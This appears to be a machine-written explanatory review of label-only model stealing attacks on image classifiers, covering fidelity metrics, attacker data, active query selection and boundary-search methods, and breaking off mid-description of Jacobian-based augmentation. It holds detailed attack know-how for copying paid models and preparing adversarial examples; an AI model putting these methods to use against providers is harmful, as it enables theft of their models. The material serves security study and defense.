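# Stealing classifiers through their labels alone: boundary-seeking, active and data-free attacks, and the defenses against them

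## What is label-only model stealing, and how is its success measured?

In model stealing, also called model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that they can use but whose internals they cannot access. The attacker sends the model inputs, records its answers and trains a second model on these pairs. Tramèr and colleagues opened this line of research in 2016. The attack is label-only when the model returns a single class for each input, without a confidence score.

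These attacks target classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list. Much of the research uses classifiers for CIFAR-10. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, dog, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000.

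Given a picture of a cat, a CIFAR-10 classifier might output 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.08 spread over the other eight classes. These ten numbers, which sum to 1, are its probability vector, or soft label. The class with the largest number, here "cat", is the hard label, or top-1 label. A service that returns only hard labels gives the same answer for this picture as for one that scores 0.99 for cat, so the customer can't tell from the answer that the first picture came fairly close to "dog". *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks what a service may reveal in five levels, from least to most: the top label alone (all that a label-only attacker sees), the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw values (logits) from which the model computes its probabilities.

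### How the attack runs, and why anyone would run it

The model under attack is the target model (also called the "victim" or "teacher"), and the copy is the substitute model (also called the "surrogate", "clone" or "student"). A query is one input sent to the target and the answer it returns. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker is allowed to send or can afford.

*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes the usual loop. The attacker begins with a small seed set of inputs $S_0$ and queries the target for the label $f(x)$ of each input $x$. In round $\rho$, the attacker trains the substitute on the labeled set $\{(x, f(x)) : x \in S_\rho\}$, makes a batch of new inputs $S'_\rho$ from the old ones, queries the target once for each new input, and merges the two sets into $S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup S'_\rho$. The loop stops when the query budget runs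 out. The paper's four attacks differ only in how the attacker makes the new inputs. In the simplest attacks, the attacker instead chooses every input in advance, collects the labels and trains the substitute once.

One reason to steal a model is money. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others host models and typically charge per query, as *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes. The attacker wants to avoid the cost of developing such a model. Jagielski and colleagues cited a hardware cost of 61,000 dollars for a single training run of a Google model in 2019, and pointed out that the search for a good design often costs more than the final run, not counting the training data. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) notes that a thief can use the copy to open a rival service at lower fees.

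The other reason to steal a model is to prepare for another attack. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a model's answer, and such examples are much easier to make when the attacker can inspect the model's weights. The attacker can inspect the substitute's weights, and many examples that fool the substitute also fool the target. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add that a stolen copy makes it possible to recover training data.

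Providers may return only labels for security or product reasons. HITRUST, an organization that certifies information security, requires AI applications to reduce the precision of their outputs, for example by omitting or rounding confidence values, to limit what an adversary can extract. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, an entry in a catalog of attack techniques, observes that class scores may be present in a system that does not need them to function and whose users were never meant to have them. A photo-sorting app, for example, needs only the label "cat". Withholding scores makes the attack less effective, since every study in the *Attackers Can Do Better* survey that compared the two kinds of answer found that probabilities produced better copies than labels did. But the attacker can still run the loop described above.

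### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of how researchers evaluate these attacks, define the three common measures of success. Let $\hat f$ be the substitute, let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be test inputs with true classes $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equal 1 when the statement in parentheses is true and 0 when it is false. Then

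$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big).$$

Accuracy compares the substitute with the truth. Fidelity compares it with the target, and counts a shared mistake as a success. For the third measure the attacker makes $M$ adversarial examples on the substitute, each a slightly altered input $x'_i$ for which $\hat f(x'_i) \neq \hat f(x_i)$, and counts how many also change the target's answer:

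$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\big).$$

Transferability in effect tests whether the two models resemble each other near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the target's top class changes.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ widely. Suppose a target and a substitute each classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, with results as follows.

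| | Substitute right | Substitute wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 830 | 70 |
| Target wrong | 70 | 30 |

Suppose also that the two models give the same wrong class on 10 of the 30 images they both get wrong. They then agree on 830 + 10 = 840 images and disagree on 160, so fidelity is 84% even though both models have an accuracy of 90%.

How much fidelity and accuracy can differ depends on how accurate the two models are. If the target has accuracy $a$ and the substitute $b$, both must be right on at least a share $a + b - 1$ of the inputs, so fidelity cannot fall below that. It also cannot exceed $1 - |a - b|$, because the models disagree wherever exactly one of them is right. Two models at 90% therefore have a fidelity between 80% and 100%. For two models at 60%, the range is 20% to 100%, so accuracy alone is very weak evidence of how good the copy is.

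Which measure matters depends on the attacker's motive. An attacker who wants to sell predictions wants accuracy and would gladly correct the target's mistakes, while one preparing adversarial examples wants to copy the mistakes too. Jagielski and colleagues note that these two goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports, from attacks on three CIFAR-10 targets, that substitutes reproduce the target's correct answers much more reliably than its errors. Providers who make a model more accurate therefore also make it easier to copy with high fidelity.

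An attacker who copies a classifier by training cannot achieve perfect fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, by giving the attacker the target's own training setup. With random starting weights and a random order of examples, the copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images, with test accuracy at about 90%. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement only to 93.7%, because the graphics hardware adds some randomness of its own. This is one small dataset, and the ceiling will differ on others, but the result means that fidelity should not be judged against 100%. In the same experiment, agreement fell to 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise, so a fidelity figure applies only to the kind of input on which it was measured.

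Many different copies of a classifier can have similarly high fidelity. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied a classifier of chest X-rays, then made 5,000 variants of the copy at each of ten settings by switching off a small random share of its internal units. In the attack that used the target's probabilities, fidelity stayed near 96% throughout, but for 33% to 74% of the images, depending on the setting, at least one variant disagreed with the original copy. A single disagreement among the 5,000 variants was enough for an image to count, and even the variant that differed most did so on fewer than 4.4% of images. Someone who relies on the copy for decisions about individual patients still cannot tell from a fidelity of 96% which decisions will match the target's.

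### Copying behavior and recovering weights

A substitute that agreed with the target on every possible input would be functionally equivalent to it, but the attacker still could not know that the weights were the same, because answers alone can at best identify a family of networks that behave identically. Jagielski and colleagues give an example for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by some $c > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ does not change what the network computes. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change it either.

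A separate line of work tries to recover weights up to these symmetries, using methods from the analysis of ciphers; *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) is an early example. These attacks long required exact numerical outputs. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), the first hard-label attack, in 2024, took exponential time, and a polynomial-time attack followed. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that the later attack runs in polynomial time in general, because some events it must observe become exponentially harder to find as networks grow deeper. Hard-label attacks have since worked on some convolutional networks, the usual design for images, but convolutional networks with max pooling, a common way of shrinking an image between layers, were still an open problem as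 of August 2026.

Label-only model stealing here means copying the target model's behavior. The substitute need not share the target's weights or architecture.

### What the attacker has to start from

Stealing a classifier is far easier for an attacker who has suitable images than for one who has none. The 2025 review sorts attacks by the data available to the attacker, which orders them from strongest to weakest. The examples assume a target trained on CIFAR-10.

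| Attacker's data | Relation to the target's training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Same distribution | CIFAR-10 images |
| Problem-domain data | Same subject, different distribution | CINIC-10, another dataset with the same ten classes |
| Proxy data | Real, but unrelated to the task | Photographs of food and furniture |
| No real data | All queries are synthetic | Random noise, or pictures from an image generator |

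These categories are not sharply defined. Some papers call only the target's exact training images "original", while the review also counts unseen images from the same source. Large photo collections used as proxy data often contain some images related to the target's task, such as cats and trucks. The review still counted these collections as proxy data because more than half the images in each were unrelated.

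The bottom row is the most confusing because "data-free" has two meanings. In the strict sense, the attacker uses no real data at any stage. In the looser sense, the attacker trains the substitute without real data, but may have used real images to train a generator, the network that produces the synthetic queries. Oliynyk and colleagues object that such an attacker needs the same data as one who sends the real images as queries. They still adopt the looser meaning for their classification, partly because attacks that send no real images often rely on ready-made generators that were trained on real data. An attack that uses images from a public generator as queries is data-free only in the looser sense.

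An attacker also benefits from knowing the target's architecture, which can be reused for the substitute, and from starting with a substitute already trained on a large public image collection. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers in the review, 29 do not report whether the substitute was pretrained this way.

### Why published results are hard to compare

Those 47 papers are the largest group among the 97 that the review found on stealing model behavior. Thirty-eight of them targeted at least one CIFAR-10 classifier, and only 8 used CIFAR-100. Success on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, is a poor guide to success on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper about a defense, reports that without the defense, copies agreed with the target on 83% of CIFAR-10 images but only 49% of CIFAR-100 images.

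The papers also assume different attackers. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted attackers into 24 combinations, based on the four kinds of data, three kinds of output (labels, probabilities, explanations) and whether the attacker's model shares the target's architecture. They argue that attacks can be compared fairly only within the same combination. The most common combination, with proxy data, labels only and different architectures, has at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations have none.

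Reporting is also inconsistent, and no measure appears in all 47 papers. The table of 44 papers in *Attackers Can Do Better*, which overlaps heavily with the review's, lists 26 that report accuracy without fidelity, so more than half don't show how closely the copy matched the target. Names vary too. *DivQAT* (2025) reports "classification error" and "disagreement", which are 1 minus accuracy and 1 minus fidelity. Transferability is the hardest measure to compare across papers, because it depends on how strongly the attacker may alter each input. Across 12 papers that report it, the maximum alteration ranges from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger alterations fool almost any model more often.

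Query counts also measure different things in different papers. Some papers report how many queries the attack needed before the substitute stopped improving, while others report the query budget the researchers set. An attacker may also query the target to label a validation set, the images used for tuning the substitute, and the review recommends including those queries in the total. Most experiments in the review used fewer than 50,000 queries, while data-free attacks often used more than a million.

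Few real services seem to offer query budgets in the range that researchers study. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, recruited through personal contacts and online communities. About 37% said that outsiders could not query their model at all, some 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% set no limit. Only 13% set a limit of 100 or more, the range where most published attacks fall. A service that doesn't cap the total may still limit the rate. According to OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software-security foundation, 10,000 queries at one per minute take about a week. At that rate, a million would take almost two years.

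## How well can a classifier be copied by labeling ordinary images, and does choosing them carefully help?

In the simplest attack, the target labels a fixed set of real images and the attacker trains the substitute on them. Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, showed that this works on deep networks that return only labels. They sent about 3.4 million photographs, nearly all from ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled pictures, and discarded ImageNet's own labels. One target sorted objects into nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with 95.3% accuracy, and its copy reached 94.0%. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, and both networks started from weights trained on it, which makes this result less surprising. For recognizing facial expressions, a task much less related to ImageNet, the copy reached 83.0% and the target 88.7%.

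In a control experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained two networks on one smaller set of object pictures, one with the true labels and the other with the target's labels. The first reached 82.1% and the second 90.0%, so the target's labels worked better than the true ones for copying the target.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) needed far fewer queries. It copied four classifiers, using 60,000 random ImageNet photographs for each. The classifiers covered 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of an eye disease. The copies reached 82% to 96% of their targets' accuracy. Even the bird copy reached 89%, although only 1% of its species appear among ImageNet's classes. But these targets returned full probabilities. When the researchers kept only the top label from the 256-class target, the copy's accuracy fell to between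 76% and 84% of the original performance. The attack remains a standard test, and Baltz and colleagues used it in 2026.

### Fidelity by type of image and number of queries

Neither of these early papers isolates the effect of the images from the effect of the budget at the label-only level. In *Copycat CNN*, for example, the attacker had far more unrelated images than related ones. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues compared different kinds of images at equal budgets. They trained three CIFAR-10 targets, all of which returned only labels:

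- SimpleNet, a small convolutional network with about 5 million weights and 91.76% accuracy
- ResNet-34, a common 34-layer network with about 21 million weights, trained from scratch to 93.61%
- another ResNet-34, which started from ImageNet weights and reached 97.14%.

They ran 180 attacks against each target, one for every combination of three substitute architectures, three image sources, five query budgets and four ways of choosing or altering the images. The three sources were original data from CIFAR-10, problem-domain data from CINIC-10, and synthetic images of the ten classes, which an image generator made from text prompts. The table covers attacks on the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with query images chosen at random. It gives the fidelity of a ResNet-18 substitute, a smaller relative of the target, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

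| Queries | Original data | Problem-domain data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% | 82.24% | 69.52% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
| 20,000 | 92.40% | 87.52% | 76.19% |
| 45,000 | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

An attacker needs far fewer queries when the images resemble the target's training data. A thousand CIFAR-10 images gave about the same fidelity as 5,000 CINIC-10 images, and 10,000 gave higher fidelity than 45,000 CINIC-10 images. Synthetic images worked least well, with 45,000 giving lower fidelity than 5,000 from CINIC-10. Returns diminished for each kind of image. With the original CIFAR-10 data, the first 1,000 queries gave 82.5% fidelity, and the next 44,000 added 11 points.

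The smallest budgets in the table make the attacks look somewhat more efficient than they are, because they count only the images used for training. Each attacker also had 5,000 validation images for tuning, and the paper reports fidelity on those too, which takes another 5,000 answers from the target. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries would have to tune the substitute with a few hundred labels or none.

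An attacker would also misjudge how closely the copy matches the target. In practice, the attacker doesn't have the target's test set and has to estimate fidelity on images like those used for the queries. After 45,000 CINIC-10 queries, the substitute agreed with the target on 77.88% of the CINIC-10 validation images but on 89.64% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so the attacker would underestimate fidelity. With synthetic data, agreement was 92.94% on the attacker's own images but 77.28% on the real test set. Here the attacker would overestimate fidelity, and by a wider margin, because the synthetic images were easier to classify.

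### Why mistakes are harder to copy than correct answers

Oliynyk and colleagues also split fidelity into two parts. Let $a$ be the target's accuracy, $c$ the share of its correct answers that the substitute reproduces, and $m$ the share of its mistakes that the substitute reproduces with the same wrong class. Then

$$\text{Fidelity} = a\,c + (1-a)\,m.$$

Using 45,000 original images, a ResNet-34 substitute for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch reproduced 98.44% of the target's correct answers ($c$) but only 21.13% of its mistakes ($m$). The target was right on 93.61% of the test images, so fidelity was 93.50%, with 92.15% from shared correct answers and 1.35% from shared mistakes. For the other two targets, substitutes with the same architecture as the target reproduced more of the mistakes, 43.57% for SimpleNet and 51.40% for the pretrained ResNet-34, but still a much larger share of the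 correct answers.

From this the paper concludes that the target's accuracy limits fidelity, but the formula allows fidelity to exceed the accuracy $a$ whenever $(1-a)\,m$ is larger than $a\,(1-c)$, that is, whenever the substitute gains more agreement from shared mistakes than it loses on images the target got right. In the paper's own results, a ResNet-34 substitute reached a fidelity of 91.95% on the SimpleNet target, slightly above the target's accuracy of 91.76%.

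The paper's comparison with earlier attacks includes another exception, a fidelity of 94.09% against a target with 93.70% accuracy. That result comes from *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models* (Pape, Däubener and colleagues, 2023), which combined six pretrained networks into one substitute. The 0.4-point difference could easily be chance, because Pape and colleagues measured accuracy on one half of the CIFAR-10 test set and fidelity on the other, with 5,000 images in each half. But they also attacked two weaker CIFAR-10 targets, with accuracies of 83.6% and 88.2%, and reached fidelities of 86.96% and 90.49%. These gaps of 3.4 and 2.3 points are too large to be explained by the split, so a target's accuracy is not a general cap on fidelity. Even a single network exceeded the weakest target's accuracy, with a fidelity of 85.18%.

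The two experiments probably gave different results because the attackers labeled different kinds of images. In the 2025 experiment, the original data came from the CIFAR-10 training images, which the targets had also trained on. A network usually gets nearly all of its own training images right, so its labels for them contain few mistakes to copy, and the substitute mostly learns the correct labels. The ResNet-34 substitute above reached 96.67% accuracy, three points higher than its target. Pape and colleagues trained their targets on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave the attacker the other half. A target makes more mistakes on images it hasn't seen, and the substitute can learn those mistakes.

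The published figures fit this explanation. Solving the formula for $m$ shows that the ResNet-18 substitutes in the table reproduced about 30% of the target's mistakes after 45,000 queries with CIFAR-10 images and 43% with CINIC-10 images, although the CINIC-10 substitutes had lower overall fidelity. CINIC-10 images also led to a larger share of copied mistakes for the other two targets. For the ResNet-34 substitute trained on CIFAR-10 images, this share fell from 32% at 1,000 queries to 21% at 45,000. An attacker who wants to copy the target's errors may therefore do better with images the target has never seen.

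The only part of the paper's claim that holds up is that more accurate targets tend to yield higher fidelity, and even this depends on the attacker's data. With 45,000 original images, ResNet-18 substitutes reached fidelities of 91.71%, 93.40% and 95.44%, from the least to the most accurate target. CINIC-10 images gave the same order. With only synthetic images, the order reversed, and the corresponding fidelities were 78.78%, 77.28% and 74.00%.

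### What the substitute knows before the first query

Much of the high fidelity at 1,000 queries comes from pretraining. Both ResNet substitutes in the 2025 experiment started from ImageNet weights, so they could already tell furry animals from vehicles and mainly had to learn the target's decision boundaries. The SimpleNet substitute started from random weights. With the same target and the same 1,000 original images, its fidelity was 51.01%, compared with 82.50% for ResNet-18. With 45,000 images, the gap shrank to two points. SimpleNet is also a smaller network, but it reached nearly 92% accuracy as a target, so lack of capacity can't explain much of the 31-point gap.

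Knowing the target's architecture mattered less. When the target was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a ResNet-18 copied it better than another ResNet-34 did with up to 10,000 queries, and equally well with 20,000. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to match the substitute's size to the amount and difficulty of their own data instead of guessing the target's architecture.

Pretrained models have since become much stronger, and providers use them too. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, studied targets built on foundation models, large networks trained once on a huge dataset and then adapted to different tasks. They used vision transformers (ViT) pretrained on 14 million images in 21,841 classes and, for comparison, ResNets pretrained on the usual 1.2 million ImageNet images. They adapted the targets by training either only the last layer or all layers. The attacker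 sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, saw only labels, and used the largest vision transformer, ViT-L/16, as the substitute, training only its last layer. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Target | Accuracy, last layer trained | Fidelity of copy | Accuracy, all layers trained | Fidelity of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 73.20% | 96.54% | 90.89% |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96% | 77.85% | 97.41% | 93.96% |
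| ResNet-50 | 80.24% | 71.56% | 97.62% | 93.80% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64% | 75.39% | 98.42% | 93.10% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38% | 82.31% | 98.33% | 94.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 91.10% | 98.33% | 91.06% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61% | 94.28% | not reported | not reported |

In Raj and Varma's main comparison, fidelity was 94.28% for a ViT-L/16 target and 73.20% for a ResNet-18 target. They argue that a target with only its last layer trained consists almost entirely of public features. An attacker who downloads equally good features has to learn only one layer, and can learn much of that layer from 5,000 labels. Having the same features does not ensure a close copy if those features are weak. When a ResNet-18 copied a ResNet-18, with only the last layer trained in both, fidelity was 69.42%.

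The right half of the table weakens the general claim. When the provider trained all the layers, the ResNets became accurate too, and copies matched them about as well as they matched the vision transformers. So on CIFAR-10, most of the extra vulnerability comes from adapting models without training all their layers, or from the low accuracy of the ResNets adapted that way, rather than from foundation models as such. On a harder task, classifying 67 kinds of indoor scene, some difference remained even with all layers trained. The figures were 41% to 49% for the ResNets and 54% to 56% for the two vision transformers.

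The benefit is clearer for the attacker. Against the ResNet-18 target with only its last layer trained, a ResNet-34 substitute reached 64.53% fidelity, while a substitute based on CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and text, reached 77.12% with the same number of queries.

### Rules for choosing the next images

Active sampling chooses images based on what the current substitute has and hasn't learned, instead of drawing them at random as the attacker has done so far. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) added it to the usual loop of querying and retraining. The attacker draws the seed set at random from a pool of unlabeled images. After each round of training, the attacker runs the substitute on every image still in the pool. This requires no queries to the target, and it gives full probability vectors because the attacker owns the substitute. A selection rule then picks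 the next $k$ images to send to the target.

The attacks differ mainly in the selection rule. An uncertainty rule picks the images about which the substitute is least sure. Pal and colleagues measured this by entropy. If the substitute gives image $x$ the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, then

$$H(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log p_j.$$

An image split evenly between cat and dog has an entropy of 0.69, and one at 99% cat and 1% dog has 0.06, so the attacker would query the former. The idea is that a label teaches little when the substitute could already have predicted it. A related rule asks how far an image lies from the substitute's decision boundary. An algorithm called DeepFool looks for the smallest alteration that changes the substitute's answer, and the attacker queries the images that need the least. The target sees only the unaltered images. (Sending the altered versions as well is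 a different technique, adversarial augmentation.)

Both rules can waste queries on near-duplicates. If the substitute is unsure about one photograph of a gray cat on a gray sofa, it will be unsure about fifty others like it. A k-center rule spreads the queries out instead. It compares the substitute's probability vector for each candidate with the vectors for all images already labeled, and picks the candidate whose nearest labeled neighbor is farthest away:

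$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \text{pool}} \; \min_{z \in \text{labeled}} \; \lVert \hat p(x) - \hat p(z) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat p(x)$ is the substitute's probability vector. The attacker adds $x^*$ to the labeled set and repeats the search until there are $k$ new images. Because k-center ignores how informative each image is, Pal and colleagues also tried shortlisting images close to the boundary and then applying k-center to the shortlist.

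Under a committee rule, the attacker trains several substitutes on the same labels and queries the images on which they disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong there. Army of Thieves, a 2024 attack by Jindal and colleagues, selects its images with such an ensemble. A committee is useful only if its members differ. Pape and colleagues tracked how much the members of several kinds of ensemble disagreed during training. Variants of one network that differed only in which units they switched off soon gave almost identical predictions. Six networks with different architectures and pretraining stayed the most diverse.

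Other rules choose images using the whole pattern of answers. Marich, a 2023 attack by Karmakar and Basu, tries to make the substitute's answers follow the same distribution as the target's. If the target assigns a class to 5% of inputs, the substitute should assign it to about 5% as well. *Knockoff Nets* had already used a similar idea in its adaptive version, which learned which ImageNet categories to draw images from. It rewarded a category when the target was confident about its images, when they produced classes that had been rare among the answers, or when the substitute got them wrong. A label-only attacker can't use the confidence reward, because a label alone doesn't show how confident the target was.

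### How much the choice gains

Choosing images carefully has shown only small measured gains over choosing them at random. Pal and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier using only its labels for 10,000 to 30,000 ImageNet pictures. Random choice gave fidelities from 63.75% to 76.82%. The best rule at each budget beat it by 0.45 to 2.21 points, but the best rule varied, and an attacker can't know it in advance. Always using k-center would have gained about 1 point on average over the five budgets, and always using the combined rule about half a point. Choosing by uncertainty alone did worse than random in 6 of 15 comparisons on three image datasets. The gains were larger for a traffic-sign classifier, where k-center beat random choice at every budget, by 2.1 to 4.1 points.

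Oliynyk and colleagues tested a version of the combined rule on their synthetic pictures. The table shows how many points it changed a ResNet-18 substitute's fidelity compared with choosing pictures at random. The averages are across the three targets.

| Queries | SimpleNet | ResNet-34 from scratch | ResNet-34 pretrained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.77 | +1.92 | +1.08 | +0.41 |
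| 5,000 | −0.16 | +3.14 | −2.15 | +0.28 |
| 10,000 | +3.28 | +5.15 | +4.98 | +4.47 |
| 20,000 | +1.23 | +2.60 | +4.46 | +2.76 |

Choosing images carefully helped against every target at 10,000 queries and above. Some of the benefit may be noise, because the paper gives a single figure for each setting and the random baseline was erratic. Against the pretrained target, fidelity with random images fell from 72.14% at 5,000 queries to 69.16% at 20,000, so the 4.46-point gain over that baseline is partly due to chance. The effect was weaker with real images. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, query optimization (which can include altered images) beat random choice by 0.5 to 1.7 points at budgets up to 20,000 queries, with both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 images.

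Careful selection helps little at small budgets because it relies on the substitute's own predictions. After training on only one or two hundred seed labels, the substitute estimates class probabilities poorly, so using them to rank images is not much better than choosing at random. It may be worse, since the images that confuse a weak model include unrepresentative ones, when the model still needs ordinary examples of each class. Oliynyk and colleagues also suspect that the seed is too small for the substitute to learn which images are valuable. The gain must also disappear as the budget approaches the size of the pool, because an attacker who can label all 45,000 images doesn't need to select any.

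How much careful choice helps also depends on the pool. *Knockoff Nets* shows this most clearly, although its attack received full probabilities and used category labels for the pool. On the bird classifier, when a mixed pool of 2.2 million images included the target's own training data, the adaptive version needed 10,000 queries to match random choice with 60,000. Only a few thousand images in that pool were relevant to birds, so there was a lot to gain from finding them. When the pool was ImageNet alone, adaptive choice raised the bird copy's accuracy from 68.0% to 69.7%. Rewarding uncertainty did badly in the mixed pool, because the images that left the target unsure mostly had nothing to do with its task.

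Newer attacks have better reported results than ActiveThief. In a comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, where these attacks all used proxy data and received only labels, Army of Thieves reached a fidelity of 84.12% on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries, compared with 78.36% for ActiveThief. SwiftTheft (not SwiftThief) reached 80.67% with 20,000. For Marich, the comparison gives only accuracy, which was 71.65% after 8,400 queries. The attacks had different target and substitute models, so the differences in results can't be attributed to the selection rule alone.

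For an attacker today, downloading a strong pretrained model to use as the substitute is easier and more useful than choosing images carefully. Raj and Varma reached 90.89% on a fully trained ResNet-18 with 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, a sixth of the queries Army of Thieves used. Their target was more accurate, which probably helped, but most of the advantage plausibly came from the foundation model they used as the substitute.

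Careful choice also did not reliably produce substitutes that were better for making adversarial examples. Pal and colleagues measured transferability with fairly strong alterations. On handwritten digits, choosing images near the boundary raised it from 49.77% to 59.55%. On CIFAR-10, random choice did best at 85.76%, and the rule that favors images near the boundary did worst at 84.25%.

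## What do queries near the decision boundary add?

The selection rules described so far can only pick from images the attacker already has. An attacker who can send any input can also construct queries close to the decision boundary, where a label gives the most information about the target. This works best on the simplest classifiers.

### Finding a flat boundary by halving

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an input $x$ by its weight in $w$, sums the products, adds a constant $\beta$, and outputs "positive" if $w \cdot x + \beta > 0$ and "negative" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the set of points where $w \cdot x + \beta = 0$. This is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general.

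Suppose the target answers "positive" for input $a$ and "negative" for input $b$. The straight line from $a$ to $b$ must cross the boundary, and the attacker can locate the crossing by querying the midpoint. If the answer is "positive", the crossing lies between the midpoint and $b$; otherwise, it lies between $a$ and the midpoint. Each query halves the interval, so after 20 queries the attacker knows the crossing point to within a millionth of the distance between $a$ and $b$.

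Every crossing point $z$ gives one equation, $w \cdot z + \beta = 0$, so $d$ points give $d$ equations for the $d+1$ unknowns in $w$ and $\beta$. If the points are spread out, these equations determine everything except the overall scale, which has no effect on the labels. The points must be spread out because, for example, three points on one line do not fix a plane. For $d = 20$, this takes 20 × 20 = 400 queries, plus a few to find starting inputs with different labels.

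Probabilities make the job much cheaper. A logistic regression, the most common linear classifier, returns $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, which rearranges to

$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When the classifier returns probabilities, each query gives an exact linear equation, so 21 queries determine all 21 unknowns, including the scale. In this example, if the probabilities are hidden, the attacker needs about 19 times as many queries.

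Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found a larger factor in practice. They attacked logistic regressions trained on small tables of data, such as census records and medical measurements. Solving equations took 41 queries on average, compared with about 2,050 for Lowd and Meek's 2005 halving attack.

A less exact method, which Tramèr and colleagues call adaptive retraining, needed fewer queries than halving. The attacker has the target label some random inputs, trains a copy on them, queries new points along the copy's own boundary, and retrains. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the target on more than 99% of inputs. Unlike halving, this method doesn't use 20 queries to locate a single point. It also worked about as well when the service itself converted the inputs into features. That conversion defeats the halving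 attack because the attacker can no longer move freely along a line.

On logistic regressions with more than two classes, halving no longer did better than random inputs, possibly because the attacker must divide the searches among several boundaries (up to 45 for ten classes, one for each pair). Adaptive retraining still did better than either, exceeding 99.9% agreement with an average of 26,000 queries. The equation attack needed only about 260 queries for a similar or better result.

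Adaptive retraining also did best on support vector machines with curved boundaries, where about 2,050 queries gave over 99% agreement. But on neural networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units, neither halving nor adaptive retraining did much better than querying random inputs. With 108,200 queries on average, agreement was 99.16% on test data and 98.24% on random inputs. (The paper prints these figures as errors, but they only make sense as agreement.) When the model returned probabilities, 5,410 queries were enough for more than 99.9% agreement.

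### Using the substitute to find the boundary

Image classifiers are far larger than these networks. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so at 20 queries per point, determining even one flat boundary would take 61,440 queries, more than most published experiments use in total. A deep network's boundary is also curved, so a point on it reveals only the shape of the boundary nearby.

The queries from a halving search also make poor training data. The last ten of 20 all lie within a segment a thousandth the length of the original line, so the substitute is in effect trained on the same picture ten times. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *CloudLeak*, tried Tramèr's line-search attack on a deep network for traffic signs. After 2,150 queries, the copy's accuracy was 15.97%, compared with 70.03% for a copy trained on the same number of randomly chosen photographs of signs. They attribute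 the low accuracy to the similarity of the points.

The alternative is to let the substitute indicate where the boundary might be. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with a technique called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, using only labels:

1. The attacker collects a small seed set, for example ten images per class, queries the target for their labels and trains a substitute on them.
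2. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker computes the gradient of the substitute's score for $y$. The gradient has one number per pixel, which shows how fast the score rises or falls as that pixel gets brighter. (The Jacobian is the matrix of these gradients for all classes.) This step needs no queries.
3. The attacker moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\lambda$ in the direction of the gradient's sign:
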